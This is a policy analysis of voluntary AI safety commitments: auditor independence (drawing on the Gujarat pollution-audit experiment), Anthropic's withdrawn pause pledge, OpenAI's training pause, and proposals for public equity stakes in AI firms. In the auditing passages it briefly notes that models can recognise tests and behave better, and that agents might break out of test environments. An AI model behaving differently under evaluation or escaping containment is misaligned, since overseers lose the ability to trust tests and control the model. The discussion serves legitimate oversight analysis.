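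The order of the deadlines is also a problem. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and hold its committee meeting on 31 January, before the auditor has tested anything. To review compliance, the directors would have to rely mainly on what they heard from the staff whose work they are supposed to check. The internal standards they review might also be only a few days old. A second meeting, after the first completed audit, would be far more useful, but the companies haven't promised one.

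Even so, the dates are an improvement. In January, reporters can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, who the auditor is and where the roadmap is. A company that answers falsely could face legal action under deception law. The task force can't punish a company for missing a deadline, but its members have other powers. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, and the FTC is already investigating two of the six companies.

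### When the company picks its own auditor

An auditor hired by the company it audits can lose the contract by being strict. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million of its $20 million annual revenue from one AI developer. A harsh report could cost the firm a quarter of its revenue, while a lenient one would cost it nothing unless something later went wrong and somebody traced the failure back to the audit. The developer can get a lenient auditor just by hiring whichever applicant seems easiest to work with, without bribing or threatening anyone.

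Bullock made this objection to the Illinois audit law and to Anthropic's draft bill, but it is stronger against the Accord, because Illinois can at least punish a company that has no audit. The market for frontier audits is also tiny. An evaluator that annoys two or three of the Accord's signatories may have almost no other clients, while an accounting firm that loses one client can find hundreds of others.

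Financial auditing has long had the same problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must now hire the auditor and set its fee, and the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting. A public board inspects the auditors' work. The Accord's signatories promised an independent committee and an independent auditor. They didn't promise that the committee would choose the auditor, though they could do so without a law.

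### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors respond to the way they are hired comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant traditionally chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). From 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they picked 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

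Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the readings at a random fifth of the places where auditors had taken them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent teams measure pollution at plants in both groups. Under the old system, the auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change can't be explained by better auditors getting the work.

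Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, a moderate drop relative to how much pollution varies between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. But it is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can give false reports on a large scale, and that the same auditors will report more honestly under different terms. Both findings should apply to AI, since they have more to do with auditors' incentives than with what is being audited. Repeat measurements would also be practical, since a second team could rerun a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests as long as the company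 kept the same version of the model available.

Other features of the Gujarat system have no equivalent in the Accord. Auditors there could compare a plant's measurements with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed limit on how likely a model can be to break out of a test environment. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better. Random assignment would help less with six companies and a handful of qualified evaluators than it did with hundreds of plants, particularly if each evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems.

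The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, while the Accord's auditors will report to the company's own directors. In Gujarat, an accurate report therefore gave the owner a reason to clean up. Making the Accord's auditors more honest would help directors who want to know the truth, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to act on what the auditors found. Gujarat's old system also produced many false reports even though it had a law, a numerical limit and a regulator behind it, which should worry the Accord's supporters.

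The six companies could copy the parts that do carry over. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and at one of those meetings they could set up a common fund for audits. CAISI could then assign an evaluator to each company and pay a second one to repeat some of the tests. The extra cost would be small for companies of their size, so it would not be a good reason for a company to insist on picking its own auditor.

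### Promises a company can take back

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if it didn't yet have the safeguards the policy required for them. This unilateral commitment was the industry's best-known promise to stop, but Anthropic dropped it from the third version of the policy, published in February 2026.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. It would instead publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. *Time*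 reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competition is serious, and many people who worry about AI accept some version of it. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and by 2026 its models were much closer to the level at which the promise might have required it to pause. A commitment to pause is useful when the company would rather not pause, and if the company can remove the commitment before then, outsiders get very little protection from it. The organizers of the Center for AI Safety's November statement cited the change as one of their reasons for calling the company unsafe.

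Anthropic did announce the change and give its reasons, which is better than keeping the text and quietly ignoring it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a large developer rewrite its safety framework but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So even the strictest state law on these frameworks would not have kept the promise in place. OpenAI had already loosened its own terms in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

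Anthropic could have addressed the competition problem by promising to pause at a certain level of danger if Google and OpenAI did too, and if outsiders could verify that all three had stopped. It would not have to pause while its rivals refused, so it would have less reason to withdraw the promise. The promise would also put some pressure on the rivals, who would have to explain why they wouldn't join.

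In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps are better evidence that a company takes safety seriously than signing the Accord, because they cost something immediately. A company that pauses training has to find other uses for expensive chips, and it earns no subscription revenue from a model it doesn't release.

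But OpenAI can resume training whenever it chooses. Customers can see that a model isn't on sale, but not whether the company uses it internally or has really stopped a training run. To check, outsiders would need access to records of what OpenAI's chips were doing. The pause also applied only to training. Basu reported that on 29 September OpenAI introduced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, including a personal assistant.

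The two cases suggest that what a company does depends less on its written promise than on the pressure it faces at the time. Anthropic dropped its promise in a month when few voters were thinking about AI agents, and OpenAI paused during the worst run of incidents the industry had seen. If that's right, a voluntary pause is most likely just after something has gone wrong, too late to prevent it.

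### Progress or a substitute for law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The companies signed the Accord within weeks of the worst incidents and had dates for it by early December. Congress passed no frontier AI law in that time, and even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would take 18 months to come into effect. An imperfect audit in spring 2027 could catch a problem that a much better audit in 2029 would catch too late.

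They can also say that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. If Congress fixed the method now, companies might have to run tests that are useless in two years. Under a voluntary scheme, companies can try different methods and legislators can copy the best. Something similar has already happened with safety frameworks. Leading companies were publishing them voluntarily before California and New York required them, so those companies could hardly say the requirement was impossible to meet.

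But legislators can learn from the audits only if somebody outside the companies sees the results. If the companies keep all six audits private, legislators will know roughly as much in 2028 as they do now. This argument depends on publication more than any other does, and the Accord doesn't require the companies to publish.

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that they make a law less likely. The bargaining model explains why a company would want this, and the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that commitments can have this effect. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) quotes Trump as calling the Accord "a form of protection". He presumably meant protection for the public, but legislators who dislike regulation can also cite the Accord as a reason not to pass a law. One such legislator, Cruz, objected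 to Warner's bill on the day the Accord was signed.

So far the Accord doesn't seem to have relieved much pressure. The FTC's investigations grew after the signing, and by early December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. The elections may have hidden some of the effect, since a Congress under the same leadership might have used the Accord as an excuse to wait. The Accord probably did the public little harm in the autumn of 2026, because Congress was unlikely to pass a strict law before the elections anyway. From January, with Democrats in control of both chambers, delaying a law because of the Accord could do more harm.

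In the Accord's closing lines, the six signatories declare that they will carry out the four layers whether or not a law requires them. A bill requiring only those four layers would test their intentions, because it should add almost nothing to their work except paperwork. If a signatory lobbied against it, the most likely reason would be that it wanted to keep the option of stopping. A signatory could still reasonably oppose a bill that went further or that included sweeping federal preemption.

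### How to judge a commitment

A useful commitment is specific enough that even opponents would agree on whether the company had kept it. It has a date, or at least a clear trigger. Someone outside the company can check compliance, and the results are published. The company also stands to lose more by breaking the commitment than by keeping it. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company under no legal duty has mostly its reputation to lose.

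| Commitment | Specific | Dated | Checkable from outside | Results published | Costly to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | No | About half, from public documents | One of the eight commitments | Reputation only |
| The Accord, with the December deadlines | On who does the checking, but hardly on what counts as safe | Hiring and standards, but not audits | The roadmap; the rest only if companies cooperate | Only the roadmap | Reputation and the White House's displeasure |
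| Anthropic's pause policy, 2023 to 2026 | Fairly | Triggered by a model's abilities | Partly, through Anthropic's own test reports | Many of them | Reputation; Anthropic could also rewrite it |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Little detail on which safeguards would end it | A start but no end | Hardly | Only the announcement | Reputation, and perhaps trouble in court |

A company could make a much stronger commitment than any of these without waiting for Congress. For example, it could promise that by 30 April 2027 an evaluator chosen by CAISI will test whether its agents can get out of a sealed network and will publish a summary within 30 days, whatever the result. To make the promise expensive to break, the company could write it into its contracts with large customers and let them cancel without a fee if it missed the date. It could also repeat the promise to investors when it sells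 shares, since securities law punishes false statements to investors much more reliably than anyone punishes a broken pledge to the White House.

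## What money, services and shares have companies offered?

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has made a payment than whether it has kept a promise to be careful. In 2025 and 2026 AI companies sold software to federal agencies for almost nothing, paid towns near data centres and promised to cover the cost of the data centres' electricity. OpenAI also proposed a far more unusual measure, a fund through which the public would own 5% of every leading American AI developer.

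### Nearly free licences for federal agencies

In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, to federal executive agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, soon made similar deals with OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic also charged $1 and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

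These deals are contracts, so the government can hold a company to its price only until the term ends. If the ordinary price were $20 per person per month, an agency with 50,000 employees would owe $12 million a year once the offer expired, and by then its staff would have built their work around the product. Software companies often give large customers a cheap first year for this reason, so the licences could have made commercial sense without any political pressure.

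Officials wanted agencies to use more AI without spending much, and the licences met that demand, but they did nothing for people worried about jobs, children or electricity bills. They also gave the companies little protection. Only about six months after Anthropic's $1 offer, Hegseth demanded new contract terms and then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

### Payments to towns near data centres

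In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer, Related Digital, sued. The township settled the next month and let the project go ahead in return for about $14 million, including $8 million for local fire departments and $4 million to preserve farmland.

A court approved the settlement, so the township can go back to a judge if the developer breaks it, which makes it much stronger than a promise in a press release. But $14 million is only about 0.2% of the project's expected $7 billion cost, and the township settled while facing a lawsuit it might not have been able to afford. This differs from the bargaining model, in which the company concedes because it fears a law, since here the township had more to fear than the developer.

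A town can also gain when a company pays its ordinary taxes. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask local governments for property tax reductions on its data centres. A town needs no special agreement to enforce this, because it can refuse to grant a reduction.

Payments like these address complaints about strained local services and lost farmland, but they won't satisfy residents who object to the noise or don't want anybody to train larger models.

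### Promises about electricity bills

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those centres need, whether or not they use the power. Anthropic didn't sign, but it had made a similar promise in February.

The White House can't fine a company for breaking the pledge, but state utility commissions can make the same terms binding because they approve the rates that many large customers pay. Ohio's commission did this in July 2025 for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. Those data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

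A binding rule matters most if a data centre closes early. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on power lines for a data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the company leaves after five years, the utility still has $150 million to recover, and its other customers may have to cover it.

A company that pays for its own power and grid connection can still raise its neighbours' bills, because its demand pushes up the market price of electricity. If the price rises by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $4.50 more. Anthropic promised to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover such increases where new power plants weren't yet running. That is better than a promise to pay only for grid connections, but the size of the payment depends on an estimate Anthropic helps to make.

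The pledges address utility bills, which were among the main objections in the November ballot measures. Voters still sided against data centres nearly everywhere, eight months after the pledges were signed.

### From a policy paper to a 5% stake

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report cited by Tom's Hardware. The public knew little about the idea until April 2026, when OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed ways to share the gains from AI. One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI produced.

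According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), the fund would invest in both frontier developers and other companies that use AI. Tech Policy Press criticized its "vague mechanisms". A government could set up such a fund with tax money, without asking OpenAI for a share.

In May the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, published *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which argued that if income shifted sharply away from wages, people would probably need "durable stakes in the systems creating value". It listed public wealth funds among the ideas worth piloting, along with higher taxes on capital and windfall profits. The foundation wanted to work out who would finance and run such schemes, but it didn't offer any shares.

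Politicians on the left and right then took up the subject. At the start of June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" with the companies. He added that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", Deutscher reported.

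Trump's remarks surprised some of the companies he was talking about. He had said that all the major developers would come to the White House the following week, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) found that nobody had scheduled a meeting. His advisers hadn't settled on a plan for the shares. Mueller's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the new government-backed investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

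On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had discussed a public stake of about 5%. He had raised the idea of public ownership with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent, and had recently spoken to Sanders. Under his plan, every leading American developer would put the same percentage of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. The report came six days after OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

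### What the stake would be worth

In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $125 each. If the fund paid out 4% of its value every year, each person would get about $5 a year.

Comparing OpenAI's 5% to Alaska's fund makes the 5% look more generous than it is. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into the fund since 1976 and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, and this year's dividend is $1,200, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). The fund is worth only about twice as much as OpenAI's 5%, but it pays dividends in a state of around 740,000 people.

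| Fund | Total value | Value per person | 4% of that, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of several developers worth $5 trillion together (invented figure) | $250 billion | $735 | $29 |
| Sanders's fund, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $91 billion | $123,000 | $4,900 |

Alaskans get much less than the last figure because the fund also helps pay for the state budget. A national fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion to give every American $1,000 a year. If each company contributed a 5% stake, the contributing companies would have to be worth $170 trillion in total, far more than the whole American stock market.

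If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the stake would be worth $1,250 per person and could pay $50 a year. But the company will probably issue more shares to raise money and pay staff, which would shrink the public's percentage. If it issued 25% more shares, a 5% stake would become 4%.

The fund would need cash to pay out even $5, and shares in a company like OpenAI don't provide it. Fortune (2026) cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss for OpenAI in 2026. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund could instead sell a few of its shares each year, and it would keep its value if the price of the remaining shares rose fast enough.

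Of these payments, only those under Sanders's plan would make a noticeable difference to someone who loses a job to AI. The 5% stake therefore does little about the fear of unemployment, one of the main reasons OpenAI and others give for sharing the gains. It might do more for people who think it unfair that a few investors own so much of AI.

### What Altman's proposal left open

Reports in June described the stake as a donation. If the government instead bought it at the March valuation, taxpayers would pay $42.6 billion and could lose money. With a donation, they could gain less than they hoped but wouldn't lose money. The donation's value would still be uncertain because shares in an unlisted company have no agreed market price (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*).

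It isn't clear whether the public's shares would carry votes. Votes might make little difference, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a special class of shares that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board. The foundation also has sole authority over safety and security decisions, according to a July commentary in Fortune (2026). A government with 5% of the ordinary votes couldn't appoint a majority of directors or overrule the foundation.

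**The right to sell.** A fund that could sell its shares at any time could raise cash and spread its money across other industries. Other investors would worry that a large sale might push down the price, so a company would probably ask the fund not to sell for a period.

**Who would manage the money.** If the earnings went into the general Treasury, Congress would have to vote on how to spend them. A separate fund would need its own managers, and the parties would probably fight over who appointed them. They also disagree on what the money is for. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) predicted that Democrats would favour health care, education and housing, and Republicans would favour tax cuts.

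**The role of Congress.** The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel grew out of grants under the CHIPS Act. No similar law covers AI developers, so according to Axios, a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Nolan mentions that a deal might instead go through an existing or new body affiliated with the government.

Trump Accounts offer a partial way around the problem. On the day the *Financial Times* story appeared, the Treasury said it would accept large charitable gifts of shares for the accounts. *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* limits this to shares in publicly traded companies. OpenAI can't give shares this way until it lists, which it has postponed. Google's parent and Meta are already listed and could presumably find a way to give shares now. Children would benefit from the shares without the government keeping a stake, but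 adults would get nothing.

### Sanders's plan for half of each company

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Like Altman, he points to Alaska as a model, but his plan is compulsory, ten times as large and designed to give the public control. The bill would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so an investor who owned 1% of the company would then own 0.5%. Under Altman's plan, the same investor would keep 0.95%.

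The tax would apply to companies whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes large data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other large businesses, such as Google, would have to split off its AI work, and the fund would own half of that part only. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number, so the public's half couldn't shrink.

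| Question | Altman's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | About 5% | 50% |
| Voluntary? | Yes | No |
| Votes and board seats | Undecided | Both |
| Manager | Undecided | Seven commissioners, whom the president nominates from congressional lists and the Senate confirms |
| Annual payout | Undecided | 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs |
| Protection against new share issues | None announced | A further tax on each issue |

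No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and none could own shares in a company the tax covers. They would publish their votes every quarter. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. It also says the first payout could exceed $1,000 per person.

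The fund would struggle to find the cash for that payout. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill no distribution may require the fund to sell its shares. Unless the commissioners chose to sell some anyway, the money would have to come mainly from company dividends, which many AI developers don't pay. With half the votes, the commission could press companies to pay them, but a company losing money would have to borrow or cut its research to do so. If share prices fell, the payments would fall too, though Sanders's office is right that taxpayers wouldn't lose money they had invested.

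The bill might not survive in court either. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge it under the Constitution. Their obvious argument would be that taking half a company is a seizure of property rather than a tax, so the government must pay for it.

Still, in a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. A survey question can't easily convey the effect on pensions, many of which hold shares in these companies, but the result suggests that a 5% stake may look small to many of the people it is meant to please.

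### The arguments for and against a public stake

The best argument for public ownership is that AI may move income from workers to the owners of machines. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will mostly go to whoever "owns the robots" unless many more people own a part of them. AI companies also built their models from books, art, code and conversations that millions of other people had created, so Sanders argues that the public is already owed a share.

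Trump said that if Americans benefited from the success of AI, "they're going to like it better". Nolan observed that a small donation before a stock market listing would cost OpenAI relatively little and win it a lot of political favour.

Requiring every developer to take part, as Altman insists, would also protect OpenAI. If OpenAI alone gave away 5% of its shares, its investors would bear a cost that Anthropic's wouldn't. But the same percentage would burden some companies more than others. Google's parent and Meta would hand over $50 billion for every $1 trillion of their market value, including a share of advertising businesses that have little to do with frontier models. Sanders's rule about splitting off the AI business would avoid this, but it would break up the companies.

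Rivals suspected another motive. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one person told the Washington Examiner. Fortune argued in June that a public stake in companies losing so much money would be a bailout. It clearly would be if the government paid for the shares. A donated stake would give OpenAI no cash, but politicians who had promised voters a dividend might find it harder to let the company go bankrupt. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

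Some critics would rather tax the companies. Axios mentions proposals to take a share of pre-tax income and to tax tokens, the pieces of text that models process. A profits tax would collect nothing from OpenAI while it loses money, whereas a shareholder can gain from a rising share price long before the company makes a profit. A token tax would bring in cash immediately, but customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. The Fulcrum accepts the idea of a fund but objects that a single 5% contribution is too small. It proposes that the government borrow regularly and invest the money for ten years at a time.

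Many Republicans were uneasy about state ownership. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher". The head of an AI trade association told Mueller that companies needed guardrails and federal legislation more than a cash infusion.

### How the other companies responded

In June, a person familiar with Anthropic's contacts with the administration told the Washington Examiner that they had not included "any conversations around equity". This seems to conflict with a report by the news site NOTUS that officials had talked to several leading companies besides OpenAI. Anthropic's policy framework that month mentioned sovereign wealth funds and expressed support for investment accounts for citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, but it didn't offer the company's own shares.

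Executives at Meta and Microsoft were unenthusiastic about government stakes in June, according to Mueller. Google had given no sign by early July that it would contribute. xAI declined to comment on Trump's remarks. Elon Musk has proposed that the federal government send cheques to people who lose their jobs to AI, which would not require xAI to give up any shares.

OpenAI declined to comment to the *Financial Times*. An AI lobbyist doubted that any company, even those that had praised the idea, would make a real effort to make it happen.

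### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any frontier AI company has given the government shares under Altman's plan or signed an agreement to do so. The Congressional Research Service reported in late August that the White House had released no details as of July, and none seem to have appeared since. The controls and audits in September's Accord don't involve shares, nor do the deadlines the companies agreed with the Super Intelligence Force.

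Sanders's bill, S. 4825, hasn't passed and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control. Democratic majorities will improve the chances of a hearing, but a plan to take half of every large AI company would still need votes from many moderate Democrats and the signature of a president who has talked about voluntary stakes. A smaller compulsory stake might win over more moderates, and legislators can already bargain upwards from Altman's 5%.

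## Would a government that owned shares still regulate the company?

A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever one of its own rules made the company less valuable. When the 5% proposal became public, Axios pointed out that the government would have a vested interest in any decision to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Ownership could also give politicians more ways to control a company and use it for their own ends.

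### How a rule costs the owner money

Suppose Congress requires outside tests that delay each new OpenAI model by three months. OpenAI sells less, so investors expect lower profits and pay less for its shares. If the company was worth $852 billion and its value falls by 10%, or $85.2 billion, an owner of 5% loses $4.26 billion and an owner of 50% loses $42.6 billion.

The smaller loss is roughly what the federal government spends in five hours, or about $12.50 per American, and the government would realize it only by selling its shares. A president who wanted the rule would be unlikely to drop it to avoid that loss.

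A government should consider the company's losses even if it owns no shares, because investors and employees are citizens too. Ownership distorts the decision when officials count part of the loss twice. Say the tests would prevent $100 billion of expected harm to people outside OpenAI and cost the company $85.2 billion, so they are worth requiring. An official who adds the government's own loss on a 5% stake gets a total cost of about $89.5 billion and still approves the rule. With a 50% stake, the total is $127.8 billion, and the official rejects a rule that would have made the country better off.

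On these numbers, a 5% stake would change only decisions that were already close. But the example assumes an official who cares about everybody. Someone whose job is to grow a public fund might ignore the $100 billion of harm, and would then oppose the rule no matter how small the stake was.

A government that owned shares in only one developer could also profit from restricting that developer's competitors. When the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026, some customers may have turned to OpenAI. If the government had owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, it could have profited from its own order. Altman's condition that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage would remove much of this incentive, but the government could still gain from rules that hurt smaller developers outside the fund.

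### The government already taxes profits

The best reply to these worries is that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a rule that cuts a company's annual taxable profit by $10 billion costs the Treasury $2.1 billion. Shareholders lose the other $7.9 billion, of which an owner of 5% loses $395 million. A 5% stake would increase the government's interest by less than a fifth. Corporate tax hasn't stopped the United States from regulating banks and airlines, so a much smaller interest is unlikely to. A 50% stake is different, because it would nearly triple the government's interest.

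The comparison works less well for OpenAI while the company is losing money, because it pays little or no corporate tax now and can use its losses to reduce later tax bills. For some years, the shares might be the government's main financial interest in OpenAI.

Shares also attract more political attention than tax does. If a safety rule reduces tax receipts, the loss is spread over many years and mixed with everything else that affects the budget, so hardly anybody could say how large it was. But a listed company's share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, and any reporter can multiply the fall by the number of shares the government owns. The official in charge of the shares will have to explain the loss. If the government has promised dividends, citizens may also object to the rule.

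Voters' objections would depend on the size of the dividend. If Sanders's proposed fund lost 10% of its value, a payment of about $1,030 per person would eventually fall by $103, which many people would notice. A 5% stake in OpenAI might pay $5 per person, so a 10% fall in the company's shares would reduce the payment by 50 cents. A fund large enough to help people who lose their jobs to AI would therefore also give voters a reason to defend AI companies' profits. The pressure would be strongest shortly before an election, or when the government was about to sell its shares.

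Who held the shares would also matter. The Commerce Department already tests models and can restrict their export, and the main frontier AI bills in Congress would put the new regulator there too. If Commerce also managed the public's shares, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for both the share price and decisions that could lower it.

### Owners who use the company for politics

Free-market critics worry more that the government would interfere with companies than that it would regulate them too leniently. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted in its *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that companies would spend more time "currying favor with Uncle Sam rather than consumers". Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks also warned that public stakes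 could lead to nationalization.

A government that owned shares might press a company to build a data centre in a politically useful state, or to keep a failing one open. The temptation to interfere is greater with a chatbot, because a president might care a lot about how it answers questions about him. Foreign customers would also see this risk. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters, in a story carried by CTV News, that buyers in Europe and Asia would reconsider whether American models were neutral, and that other countries might demand similar stakes before letting the companies sell there.

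How much an owner can interfere, and how much it loses from regulation, depends on the kind of share.

| Holding | Does a costly rule reduce its value? | Formal control over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Yes | None, or votes that must follow the board's advice |
| Voting shares | Yes | In proportion to the votes, so 5% is rarely decisive and 50% usually is |
| Golden share | Hardly, if it pays no dividends | A veto over decisions that the company's charter lists |

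The United States received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company (Fortune, 2025). US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send jobs abroad or close certain plants early. The share pays no dividends, so the government loses nothing on it when pollution rules cut US Steel's profits.

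In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Lutnick called the chief executive and said that Trump would use the golden share's veto to block this, and the company dropped the plan. The workers benefited, but a politician had made an ordinary business decision for a steelmaker. A president could as easily use such a power to reward a politically friendly town as to protect a necessary plant.

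A golden share in an AI company could be designed for safety, for example by letting the government veto the release of any model that failed a published test. The government would have no dividends to lose by using the veto. But this would be a licensing system created by contract, without a vote in Congress. Without published tests, the company would depend on officials' goodwill, as Anthropic did in June.

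### What happened after the government bought into Intel

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the closest American precedent for a government stake in an AI company. The Trump administration had invested directly in at least ten companies by June 2026, according to PYMNTS, and the Intel investment is among the best documented.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the company agreed on 22 August 2025 to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company. In return, the department would release $5.7 billion in grants already awarded under the CHIPS Act and pay $3.2 billion under a programme for secure military chips. The price works out at $20.47 a share, less than the market price.

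Intel had little room to refuse. Earlier that month, Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that include Intel's notes of a call from David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. According to the notes, Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for the directors recorded him as saying that he couldn't predict the consequences if Intel rejected the deal. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

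An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Tan, Lutnick and others in March 2026 (The D&O Diary, 2026). He says the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say it negotiated and got better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December. Whatever the judge decides, the deal was much less voluntary than Altman's offer appears to be.

The government's Intel shares carry votes, although Lutnick told CNBC before the deal that they would not, according to Fortune (2025). The Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. If everyone votes, opponents of the board therefore need more than 55% of the other shareholders' votes to win, so a supposedly passive owner can make it harder for investors to replace bad directors. The department may also vote as it likes on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship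 with the government, and an official could interpret that exception broadly.

The government also received warrants that let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. If Intel's shares were trading at $100 when it sold the foundry, the government could make about $19 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants last five years. During that time, they give Intel's directors a strong reason to keep a business that has been losing billions of dollars a year, even though the government has no seat on the board.

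**Conditions on public money.** Intel had already received $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants, on terms that let the government take money back or share in profits. Intel announced in a press release that the deal removed those terms. The deal also released Intel from most of its other obligations under the grant agreement, as far as the law allowed. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained to Lutnick that the government had invested "without any conditions or safeguards".

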